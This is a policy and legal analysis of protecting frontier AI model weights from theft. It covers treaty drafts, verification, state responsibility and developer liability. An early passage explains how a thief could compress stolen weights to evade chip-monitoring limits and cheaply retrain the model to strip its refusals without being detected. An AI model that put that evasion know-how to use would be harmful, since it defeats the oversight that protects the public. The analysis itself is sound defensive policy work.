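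The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is less than developers used for many models already in service. Owners could keep running those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025 and saw no way to stop people from using those whose weights were already public. The draft does not require anyone to secure the weights of the closed models, count the copies or report a loss.

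This gap would matter more under a halt than it does today. Open-weight developers keep training, so a stolen frontier model now loses its lead over freely available models within months. If the treaty stopped that training, the thief's lead could last as long as the treaty, unless a developer published an equally capable model.

The draft's limits on chips would hinder some thieves. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a three-terabyte model would not fit. But if the developer stored each weight in 16 bits, a thief could compress each to 4 bits, with some loss of quality, and shrink the model to 0.75 terabytes, which would fit.

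Retraining the model to remove its refusals would probably go undetected too. A model of that size has about 1.5 trillion weights, and by a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Training on a million tokens would therefore take roughly 10^19 operations, a thousandth of the draft's monitoring threshold.

Scher and colleagues focus on training partly because, in August 2025, they did not think running existing models would do much to bring superintelligence closer. They also write that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, a treaty must control its use as well as its training. In 2026, unreleased models found cryptographic weaknesses. These findings are not a catastrophe, but they are a reason to consider such controls now. Protection against theft would be an obvious first step.

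### Would weak security be a breach?

The draft contains some security duties, but none requires states to protect their developers' model weights. The Technical Body must maintain "robust security practices". Each state must set up secure ways to report and contain accidental discoveries in restricted areas of research, a duty that covers ideas rather than models. Monitored facilities need physical protection, mainly to stop people from tampering with the chips or removing them.

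MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* describes the Technical Body as coordinating security standards at these facilities, which goes further than the wording of the draft article. Scher and colleagues recommend better protection of AI projects against terrorists and rogue states only in an appendix, among steps governments could take before any treaty.

A state would therefore not be in breach merely because its developers had poor security. The draft allows forceful measures only on credible evidence that a state or group is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence, or is about to. An accuser could cite Article I, under which states may not "permit" activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. But permitting something usually means knowingly allowing it, and a company whose model is stolen has not knowingly allowed the theft. If the thief then used the model in a banned training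 run, the draft would justify measures against the thief and any state that sheltered the work.

A government worried about a foreign developer's security would still have some leverage under the draft. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes, and the draft does not limit their reasons, so they could withhold approval until security improved. Any other party can raise a concern about an ambiguous situation, and the state in question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. But the approval requirement applies only to new and fairly small models, and an explanation may not make anyone's weights safer.

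One provision might discourage good security. Under the draft, states would verify compliance through "national technical means", a traditional arms control term for satellites and other remote intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues include cyber capabilities in the term, and their draft would forbid states to interfere with one another's technical means or deliberately conceal things from them. If new defences locked an intelligence service out of a foreign developer's network, the service could complain that the defences were a form of concealment.

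The complaint would be weak, because the draft requires technical means to respect international law and the developer could say that it was keeping out thieves. But drafters who wanted SL5 security should settle the point in advance. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a useful model because it includes a sentence stating that its ban on concealment did not require changes to current construction practices.

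### A treaty body as a target

For monitored training runs, states must give the Technical Body checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during or after training) on request, including the finished model. The same article forbids inspectors from taking data away from the training site, but this achieves little if the Technical Body can request the whole model.

The draft is unclear about who could see the checkpoint afterwards. Article X requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, but Article XIII denies states access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Lawyers usually let a specific rule override a general one, so the ban on access would probably prevail, but a state handing over a valuable model would want the treaty to say so explicitly. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*,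 had the agency keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. The November 2025 text dropped that protection to help the United States and China verify compliance for themselves.

Even if neither government ever saw a checkpoint, the Technical Body's store of copies would be a known target for thieves. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of having their model stolen in a given year, and the Technical Body, which holds copies of all ten, also has a 2 percent chance of a break-in. Each model's risk nearly doubles, to 3.96 percent, and the chance of losing all ten at once rises from practically zero to 2 percent. The Technical Body would need far better security than any of the companies to avoid adding much to the risk.

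Any models the treaty body held would be modest by today's standards, because monitored training runs stop at 10^24 operations, although the body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine. A body that held copies of frontier models would be a much more attractive target. The simplest precaution is to leave the weights where they are. The proposal by Scher and colleagues already allows evaluators to test models at monitored facilities, and a treaty could make on-site testing the rule.

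### Violators and outsiders

If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The United States and China must both agree to such a finding, so either can block a finding against itself. But a state may take Protective Actions on its own judgment, as a last resort, and the Council reviews them afterwards. Either country could therefore act first and veto any criticism later.

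States outside the agreement would normally not be able to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and they could face Protective Actions too. A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

The members can agree not to treat one another's measured actions as provocation, but that agreement would not bind non-members. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations, including the ban on force, override its obligations under other treaties. Scher and colleagues invoke self-defence, but to accept that argument, most governments would have to abandon the view that self-defence requires an actual or imminent armed attack.

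### Proposals that could cover security

Some other proposals come closer to regulating the security of model weights. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which developers that used more than a set amount of computation would undergo audits of their models, governance and information security. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, so bad security could itself be a reason to stop a developer's work.

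*A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with national measures to prevent uncontrollable AI and then adds international oversight. ControlAI favours independent national regulators that license advanced AI and can order a model to be shut down. Such a regulator could make the security of model weights a condition of the licence. Foreign governments would still have to believe the regulator, and few would expect a Chinese one to be independent of the Chinese government.

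In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an international agency that would set standards and monitor companies and data centres, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. He suggests RAND's security levels as a possible shared standard. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would support the agency. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Exports could resume once the state complied. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile and a handful of allied countries control their production.

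In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify countries instead of companies. The body would check whether each country's regulator met international standards, and other countries could restrict trade in AI products with any country whose regulator did not.

| Proposal | Security standard | Who inspects | What follows a failure |
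| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | None for developers' weights | Technical Body, with American and Chinese inspectors | No penalty for weak security alone |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Audits of information security above a computing threshold | Auditors under a network of national safety institutes | A pause in development |
| *A Narrow Path* | Whatever a national licence requires | National regulators | Loss of the licence or a shutdown order |
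| Belfield | Shared standard, possibly RAND's levels | National regulators and an international agency | No advanced chips until the state complies |
| Trager and colleagues | International standards that countries put into national law | International body, which checks the regulators | Loss of certification, and trade restrictions |

Cutting off chips would work slowly as a penalty, because a developer could keep running a badly guarded model on the chips it already had. The penalty would also be weakest against the countries with the most to guard, since American companies design most of the chips and China is building its own supply. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. The agreement would therefore put the most pressure on countries such as the Gulf states, which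 have few frontier models of their own, though their data centres may hold copies of American ones.

Certifying regulators suits the security of model weights well, because foreign inspectors would not need to see any company's defences. They could check that the regulator had adequate laws, trained staff and the power to impose penalties. Such checks can have consequences. When the US Federal Aviation Administration judges that another country's regulator falls short of international standards, that country's airlines cannot open new routes to the United States. But a poor AI regulator could keep its certificate much longer than a poor aviation regulator, because the theft of model weights, unlike an air crash, may stay secret for years.

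### Checking defences without exposing them

An inspector judging whether a developer's weights are secure needs to know where the copies are, who can reach them, what the alarms detect and which flaws remain. A thief wants the same information, so an inspection could make theft more likely if the inspector works for a rival government.

Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to verify than compliance with a nuclear one. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which helps to show whether the uranium is for a power station or a bomb. Chips look much the same whatever their owner has run on them. Security is even harder to measure, because a software update can introduce a vulnerability the day after the inspectors leave.

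Recent research on verifying AI agreements has mostly examined how states use their chips. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent methods, which rely on security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. Some of these methods could also help with the security of model weights.

One precaution is to keep the rival's officials out and send auditors whom both sides trust. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, both the inspected state and the state requesting a short-notice inspection would approve the inspectors. Auditors could work on the developer's premises and leave their notes and computers there. But neutrality is hard to guarantee. For decades, more than a hundred governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that the CIA and West German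 intelligence secretly owned. An auditor who had seen the defences of five frontier developers would also be worth bribing, so it would be safer for each auditor to inspect only one developer.

Auditors can also reveal less by reporting only whether a developer passed. Nuclear experts developed this idea for warheads, whose designs are secret. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on detectors that would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light. To apply the idea to AI, a developer could place a dummy file behind the same defences as its real weights, and a hired team would try to steal it with the resources of an SL3 attacker. If the team succeeded, the developer would have until a deadline to fix the weakness, and other states would learn only whether the developer had passed by then.

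Passing one test is weak evidence that a developer is well guarded. Suppose the testing team would succeed against 60 percent of badly guarded developers and 10 percent of well-guarded ones, and a developer is equally likely to be either before the test. If the team fails, the chance that the developer is well guarded rises from 50 to 69 percent. If three independent teams with the same success rates all fail, it rises to 92 percent. But nobody is likely to pay for a test on the scale of an SL5 attack.

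A rival that could order repeated tests would also learn something from each result. Ten well-chosen tests with yes-or-no results can distinguish about a thousand possible arrangements, so the agreement should fix the tests and their number in advance.

Hardware attestation could replace some of the human testing. A protected part of a chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a digital fingerprint of the software the machine is running. A remote inspector compares this fingerprint with that of an approved program, such as one that decrypts the weights only inside the chip and has no command for exporting them. If they match, the inspector knows that the machine is running the approved program, but learns nothing about the rest of the network.

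Attestation cannot show that the company vets its staff, or that no second copy of the weights sits on an ordinary server. The owner of a data centre could also tamper with the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the signing keys by attaching a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. Chinese officials would have to trust security features that an American company designed. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined state, and cite an estimate that robust mechanisms would take two to five years to develop.

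Belfield describes simpler tests that send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A slow answer suggests that a chip is busy with undeclared work or is further away than its owner claims. The tests do not measure how well anyone guards the weights.

Incident reports need not reveal much about defences, because a state can announce which model was stolen and what it can do without explaining how the thief got in. But the developer has to notice the theft and admit it. If the company hides a theft, an employee who knows about it could report it. Scher and colleagues propose protecting people who reveal treaty violations or a serious risk of human extinction, cancelling confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and offering them asylum. A hidden theft might not fit either category, so a treaty on weight security should explicitly include it.

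An evaluator embedded in the company can notice problems that a yearly audit misses, such as staff switching off controls when a deadline approaches. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and they suggest placing American and Chinese auditors inside some high-risk organisations. That may be reasonable for checking a research ban, but for weight security it would give inside access to two of the countries most likely to steal the weights.

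*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes governments' access to models from that of independent evaluators, who test safety and security. A treaty could do the same and reserve embedded posts inside developers for independent evaluators. Because these evaluators would also be insiders, they should be able to read security logs but not copy the model weights.

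The most workable arrangement would probably give the home regulator full access, each independent evaluator access to only one company, and foreign governments only test results, attestations and incident reports. A rival government would know less about a developer's weights than it can know about a power station's uranium, but it could often tell whether the developer takes reasonable care.

### What a weight-security article would need

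None of these proposals includes a complete article on weight security. The clauses described here combine elements of the drafts with earlier nuclear and European rules, and the numbers in them are illustrative.

The article would need a threshold for which weights it covers. Training computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, so states could use it to decide which models to test, perhaps starting at 10^25 operations. The article could then cover the tested models that have specified dangerous abilities no open-weight model has. It would stop covering a model once an equally capable one was available for download. It should apply to every copy of the weights, including those held by cloud companies, evaluators, governments and the treaty body, and to notes on dangerous discoveries such as the cryptographic weaknesses.

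States could require developers to meet RAND's security level 3 (SL3) within one year, and SL4 for the most dangerous models within three. RAND's levels are more specific than Resolution 1540 or the convention on nuclear material, though states would still have to agree on how to test for them. A developer that missed the deadline would have to take the model offline or move it to a better-guarded site. SL5 should remain a goal rather than a requirement until someone shows how to reach it.

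The article would also require notice of theft. A developer would tell its government within 24 hours of finding good evidence that someone had copied covered weights. The government would warn all other parties within 72 hours, even if the thief was still unknown. The American and Chinese governments could use their new incident channel for this, but the duty would apply to every party. Warning non-members too would be sensible, since criminals could use a stolen model against them as well. As Levi proposed for nuclear material, no state would face a penalty for a theft it reported on time, although deliberate concealment by officials would be a serious breach.

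Many developers could not reach SL4 without assistance, and Belfield expects them to need support from their own country's intelligence and security agencies to reach the highest security levels. Other parties to the treaty could warn them about particular thieves. Countries that host data centres but lack expertise could ask the treaty body for training and published designs. Every party would also promise not to steal covered weights. Nobody could fully verify that promise, but a state that refused to make it would have weak grounds for complaining about anyone else's security.

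The response to poor security should begin with questions, and the MIRI draft's five-day deadline for answers seems reasonable. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the developer's state would accept an independent test and have perhaps 90 days to correct any failure. If it refused, other parties could stop selling it advanced chips until its developer passed. Under the article, weak security would never justify force.

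The hardest part would be agreeing on who decides that a state has failed to meet its obligations. In a two-member council, a veto would let the accused state block every step, and removing the veto would leave its rival as the only judge. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a council of 15 members, ten of them elected, that would decide most matters by majority. A similar council in which the accused had no vote would be fairer. The United States and China would be reluctant to accept it, and might do so only if the council could recommend chip restrictions but not order them.

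## Who answers when stolen weights cause harm?

Restricting a country's chip supply may push its developers to guard their models better, but it does not compensate a hospital that criminals have shut down using a stolen model. The hospital could in principle seek payment from the thief who copied the weights, the people who used the stolen model, the developer it was stolen from, or the state where the developer is based. The thief and the users deserve most of the blame, but victims can rarely find them or make them pay. A developer is easy to find and has money, and under American law it is probably liable if it was careless. The developer's home state would be responsible only for its own failures, and the closest precedent suggests that the state would pay nothing.

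### When a theft or attack counts as a government's act

The thief and the user may be different people, since a gang can copy a model and sell it to someone else. Both would be breaking the law in almost any country. Whether a government is also responsible depends on its connection with them.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for what its agencies do, even when officials exceed their orders. If a country's military used a stolen model to shut down foreign hospitals, that country would be responsible for the attack. A state is also responsible for what private hackers do if it instructs them, or directs or controls the operation. In 2017, American prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers with paying criminal hackers to break into Yahoo. If the charges are true, Russia was probably responsible for the break-in, along with the hackers.

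A state is not responsible for a group's acts merely because it gives the group money and shelter. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' abuses, despite its support for them, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which they were committed. In 1999 a UN criminal tribunal applied a looser test, "overall control", to an organised armed group, but in the Bosnia Genocide case the Court declined to use that test for state responsibility. A government that tolerates a ransomware gang would therefore not automatically be responsible for the gang's theft of a model, though it might be responsible for failing to stop the gang.

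A state can also become responsible for others' actions by openly adopting them afterwards, as Iran did when its leaders endorsed the militants' occupation of the American embassy. A state that secretly bought stolen weights would probably not count as adopting the theft, but it would be responsible for whatever its own agencies did with the model.

Under the same rules, the developer's home state would answer only for its own lack of care, not the company's. That changes if the government holds a copy of the weights itself. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, carried the weights of its o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. If a government laboratory's staff left such a copy unprotected, the United States might have to answer directly for their negligence.

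### How much a careless state would owe

A state that failed to prevent another party's wrong may owe compensation for the whole loss or none at all. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain's full claim of £843,947, although someone else may have laid the mines. In the Bosnia case, the Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide but awarded no money, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the killings.

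The Court ruled more favorably for the claimant in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm done during a war, though Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. Because Uganda had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri, it had to prove that its failures had not caused a particular injury there. That burden may not apply to a state whose AI developer loses its weights to theft, since regulating a company is very different from occupying a district.

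A home state that hid a theft could likewise owe the whole loss if a warning would have let hospitals protect themselves in time. A state that merely had weak rules could defend itself as Serbia did, by arguing that a determined thief would have succeeded anyway.

More than one state can be responsible for the same loss. If one country's military attacked Brazil with weights stolen from a developer in another country, Brazil could claim against the attacker for the attack and against the developer's country for any failure of care. Brazil could not recover more in total than it had lost, and its own carelessness could reduce the award.

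Even a clear judgment can take decades to collect. Albania refused to pay until 1992, when it agreed to pay $2 million.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The nearest precedent for stolen weights is EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA built around a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool, as Reuters' *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) recounts, and published it online on 14 April 2017. Nobody has publicly established who the group's members were or how they got the tool.

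Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded payment in Bitcoin. Fortune (2017) reported that it affected more than 200,000 computers. In England, the National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

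NotPetya followed on 27 June. It started in an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world, using EternalBlue among other methods. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files. The shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck each lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

Governments blamed the users of the stolen tool. In December 2017 the United States, Britain and several allies attributed WannaCry to North Korea, and American prosecutors later charged three North Koreans. In February 2018 the United States and Britain attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers in 2020. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility.

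Microsoft also blamed the NSA. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the attackers had used exploits stolen from the agency. He compared the loss to the American military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. He proposed that governments report software flaws to the companies that could fix them, and he did not ask the United States to compensate victims.

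Russian president Vladimir Putin took up Microsoft's complaint three days after WannaCry began. Arab News quotes him as saying that, according to Microsoft, "the source of the virus was the special services of the United States". Microsoft's complaint, written by Smith, had said that the NSA lost the tool but had not accused it of making the virus. DW's *Putin* (2017) reports that Putin also denied any Russian role. In the Kremlin's *[Putin] Replies to journalists’ questions* (2017), he described the damage to Russia as "insubstantial", which would have left Russia little to claim. Six weeks later, if the American and British account is right, Russian officers used the same tool in NotPetya. The state-run newspaper China Daily also said that the United States should accept some of the blame.

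President Trump's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, replied that the NSA had not built the ransomware and that the culprits were the people who had. In November 2017 the White House published the rules agencies follow when deciding whether to disclose a software flaw. There is no public record that the United States accepted legal responsibility or paid any victim, or that another government made a formal claim against it.

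Governments may have stayed quiet for reasons that had little to do with the law. Those with their own hacking tools would not want a rule that made them liable for losing one, and Britain depends on American intelligence. Even so, EternalBlue is a discouraging precedent for a government hoping to hold a developer's home state responsible. The NSA is part of the American government, so its carelessness would have been attributable to the state, and it had built the tool to break into computers. A claim over a private company's general-purpose model would be harder to make. But the claimant would have one advantage, because no single fix protects against a stolen model that can look for new flaws, whereas a free fix had been available to WannaCry's victims for two months before the attack.

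### A negligence claim against the developer

In American law, the developer's own liability would depend mainly on negligence, the rule that people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that this rule already covers carelessness in storing a model. The victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a type of injury that the law compensates.

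The best authority on duty of care is *United States of America v. Stevens* (2008), a Supreme Court of Florida case about stolen anthrax. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died on 5 October 2001 after inhaling anthrax from a letter. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that poor laboratory security had let somebody take the anthrax. The government replied that it had no duty to protect Stevens, a stranger, from an unknown criminal. The majority held that a laboratory handling ultrahazardous materials owes the general public reasonable care to keep others from taking and spreading them. They reasoned that the duty grows with the risk, and that the public can do almost nothing to protect itself once such a substance is loose.

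The judges decided only whether a duty existed. They assumed the widow's allegations were true, including a history of missing samples going back to 1992, but she never had to prove them because the case didn't go to trial. In 2011 the government paid the family $2.5 million while denying fault, as PBS's *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million* reports. The case is good authority for a duty to guard dangerous things, at least in Florida, but it doesn't show what counts as adequate security.

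Ramakrishnan relies on the anthrax case when he considers an insider who steals a badly guarded model and uses it to kill many people. He concludes that negligence law would apply but the special rules on defective products would not, because the developer never sold or distributed the stolen copy. For policy reasons, courts sometimes excuse defendants from guarding against crime, but he finds that they often don't when a criminal steals something dangerous and the resulting harm is severe and highly foreseeable.

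Owners of more ordinary things are less likely to be held liable when a thief causes harm. Florida Legal Blog (2010) describes a suit by a man hurt in an accident involving a car stolen from a dealer, King Motor. His expert called the dealer's security negligent, but the courts ruled for the dealer, which had argued that the theft was unforeseeable. A developer would want a court to treat its stolen model like a car, which is useful to nearly everyone and only occasionally misused. That comparison would fit a model that writes letters, but it would be unconvincing for one that the developer had kept private because it could help make a biological weapon.

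To prove a breach, the victim must show what a reasonable developer would have done. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry takes too little care, and gives the example of tugboat owners who were held liable for not carrying radios. He adds that the law does not expect developers to adopt research that is not yet well established. A victim would therefore struggle to argue that a company should have reached SL5. It would be easier to prove an ordinary mistake, such as leaving a former employee's account open or ignoring an alarm.

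Choi thinks AI developers might be better judged as doctors are, by whether they followed an accepted practice in their field. That would give experts room to disagree while safety methods are changing quickly. For weight security, however, it would let frontier companies set their own legal standard. If they all stayed around SL3, a victim would struggle to hold one of them liable for not reaching SL4.

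The developer would also argue that the thief's crime broke the causal chain between its mistake and the harm. A crime usually has that effect only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers have published warnings about theft and misuse, so they could hardly call either unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues observe that foreseeability is a flexible idea and some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for shootings that were easy to foresee. Judges in different states could reach different results.

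### Proving that the stolen model mattered

The victim would then have to prove both that reasonable security would have prevented the theft and that the attackers could not have succeeded with a free model instead of the stolen one. Suppose the first claim has a 60 percent chance of being true and the second a 70 percent chance. Each is more likely than not, which is the usual standard of proof. But if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent. The verdict might therefore depend on whether the judge or jury considers the claims separately or together.

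Evidence will often be missing too. When a customer misuses a model on the developer's servers, the developer may have logs of it, but a thief runs the model elsewhere and won't keep logs for the victim to use. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Ramakrishnan thinks courts would help victims who have strong evidence of carelessness, because courts often relax the rules on causation in such cases. In one case he cites, a sailor's shipmates noticed he was missing more than five hours after he was last seen, and the captain chose not to attempt a rescue. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but the court awarded full damages. Judges might be similarly severe with a developer that ignored repeated warnings about a break-in. They would have less reason to relax the causation rules if the developer had made one small mistake.

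### Strict liability and its limits

Some scholars want developers to pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. American law already imposes this strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives near homes. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that strict liability suits frontier AI because some dangers come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. He says a victim has no negligence claim if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. If the same reasoning were applied to theft, the developer would have to pay even when an exceptionally skilled foreign intelligence service stole a well-guarded model.

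A 1978 Alaska case, *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund*, gives this view some support. Thieves broke into a storage site outside Anchorage and blew up about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide earlier thefts. The blast damaged buildings more than two miles away. Alaska's supreme court held the companies that kept the explosives strictly liable and ruled that the thieves' crime did not excuse the companies. But those explosives went off where the companies had stored them, whereas a thief would use the stolen model elsewhere.

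Courts may be reluctant to extend the rule to AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see the technology as socially useful. Ramakrishnan adds that, under a leading modern statement of the law, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, and that more companies will soon have models with dangerous abilities.

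His main objection is that strict liability would discourage useful products. A developer that had to pay for every misuse might make its model refuse harmless questions about medicine or computer code. This objection is convincing for misuse by customers, but much less so for theft. A company can answer its customers' questions freely and still secure the weights, so liability limited to theft would give it little reason to make the model less helpful. Such liability might make the company think harder about whether to create a very dangerous model.

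Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy applies more directly to stolen weights. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm. Spending $10 million on safety reduces the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, spending $50 million reduces it to 0.5 percent, and spending $200 million reduces it to 0.1 percent. The company can lose no more than its $5 billion, so a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is an expected loss of only $50 million. The table shows the cost of each safety programme plus the company's expected loss, in millions of dollars, assuming that a company meeting the negligence standard pays no damages.

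| Safety spending | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the $50 million programme | Negligence, if courts require the $200 million programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 + 50 = 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 + 25 = 75 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 200 + 5 = 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the company minimises its own expected costs by choosing the cheapest programme, at $10 million. A negligence rule produces a better result if courts require the $50 million programme, because the company can then escape liability by adopting it. But if courts require the $200 million programme, the company saves money by spending $10 million and risking liability. The most expensive programme is easily the best for society when all $200 billion of possible harm is counted, with a total expected cost of $400 million against about $2 billion for the cheapest.

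Ramakrishnan writes that negligence liability gives the company a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes. His numbers support this for the $50 million programme but not the $200 million one. They do support his larger conclusion that lawsuits cannot replace rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

### Why a developer might avoid looking for a theft

Any kind of liability gives a company a reason not to learn too much about its own security failures. Investigating a suspected theft may produce the evidence a victim needs to prove the theft and the mistake behind it. If managers knew of a weakness and did nothing, a jury might also award punitive damages, which can exceed the victim's loss. A company that keeps few access logs and investigates little has less to hand over in court. Levi saw the same problem with governments that lose nuclear material.

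Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He argues that strict liability would not solve the problem, since it makes evidence that the model caused harm even more costly to the company. But negligence offers a partial remedy, because a jury may well consider a failure to keep logs careless in itself.

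He suggests that legislatures could also make a developer that lost a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. They could make directors personally liable after certain catastrophes if the company had failed to use a safety measure that a comparable developer already used. For weight security, that would create a legal duty to keep up with the company's peers. It could also discourage companies from being the first to adopt a better security measure, if each expected its rivals to wait.

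Extra damages for concealing a theft would work better if the law also rewarded developers for disclosing thefts promptly. A legislature could, for instance, bar punitive damages against a developer that reported a theft within a day. Victims would keep their right to ordinary compensation.

### What California and New York add

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required more than disclosure from developers. Choi quotes the bill's requirement that developers take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The bill would also have required them to protect model weights from theft. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that it focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them.

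A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify how strong that security must be.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. But its definition of these incidents covers the theft of weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". A company that found a copy of its best model on a criminal's server would apparently have no duty under that clause to report it until somebody was hurt or killed. This is a serious gap, since a report is most useful before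 an attack. The EU's Code of Practice is better here because its signatories promise to report the theft itself.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators first passed covered the theft of weights whenever it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Hochul and the legislators then agreed on amendments that brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. The act still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

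Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives the victim of a stolen model a right to compensation. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, and New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act. But the laws could help a victim's negligence claim, because courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness. A company that publicly promised to check every copy of its weights, and then stopped, would have trouble arguing that the checks were unnecessary.

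Federal law could remove this help. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Congress could override both statutes, though as of August 2026, according to Axios, the main AI-specific law it had enacted dealt with intimate images published without consent. Ramakrishnan mentions a federal proposal that would override state laws and create a duty, enforced by federal officials, to prevent foreseeable harm to users. If Congress replaced ordinary negligence claims with such a duty, a hospital attacked with a stolen model could end up with less protection than it has now, because it is not a user.

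### A victim in another country

Suppose the hospital is in Brazil and the developer in California. The hospital can sue in California, because courts there have authority over companies based in the state. The company could argue that Brazil is a more convenient place for the trial, which has worked against foreign victims before. After gas from an American-controlled pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, a New York judge sent their claims to the Indian courts. The Indian government had sought more than $3 billion, and settled in 1989 for $470 million. The Brazilian hospital would have a better argument for staying in California than the Bhopal victims had for staying in New York, because the evidence about the company's security would be in California, whereas the Bhopal plant was in India.

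The hospital's claim might also fail if its losses were purely financial. Negligence law readily compensates people for bodily injury and damaged property, but Choi notes that courts often reject claims for financial loss alone. The family of a patient who died when the machines failed would have a stronger case than a clinic that lost a week's income, and a Brazilian bank that had to replace its encryption might recover nothing.

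If the hospital sued in Brazil instead, it would need an American court to enforce the judgment unless the developer had money in Brazil. American courts usually enforce foreign judgments for money, but they can refuse if the foreign court had no authority over the company. A developer that had never offered the model in Brazil would raise that objection.

Europe's new product-liability law covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without requiring victims to prove carelessness. But a manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market, so the law would not help victims much against a developer whose unreleased model had been stolen.

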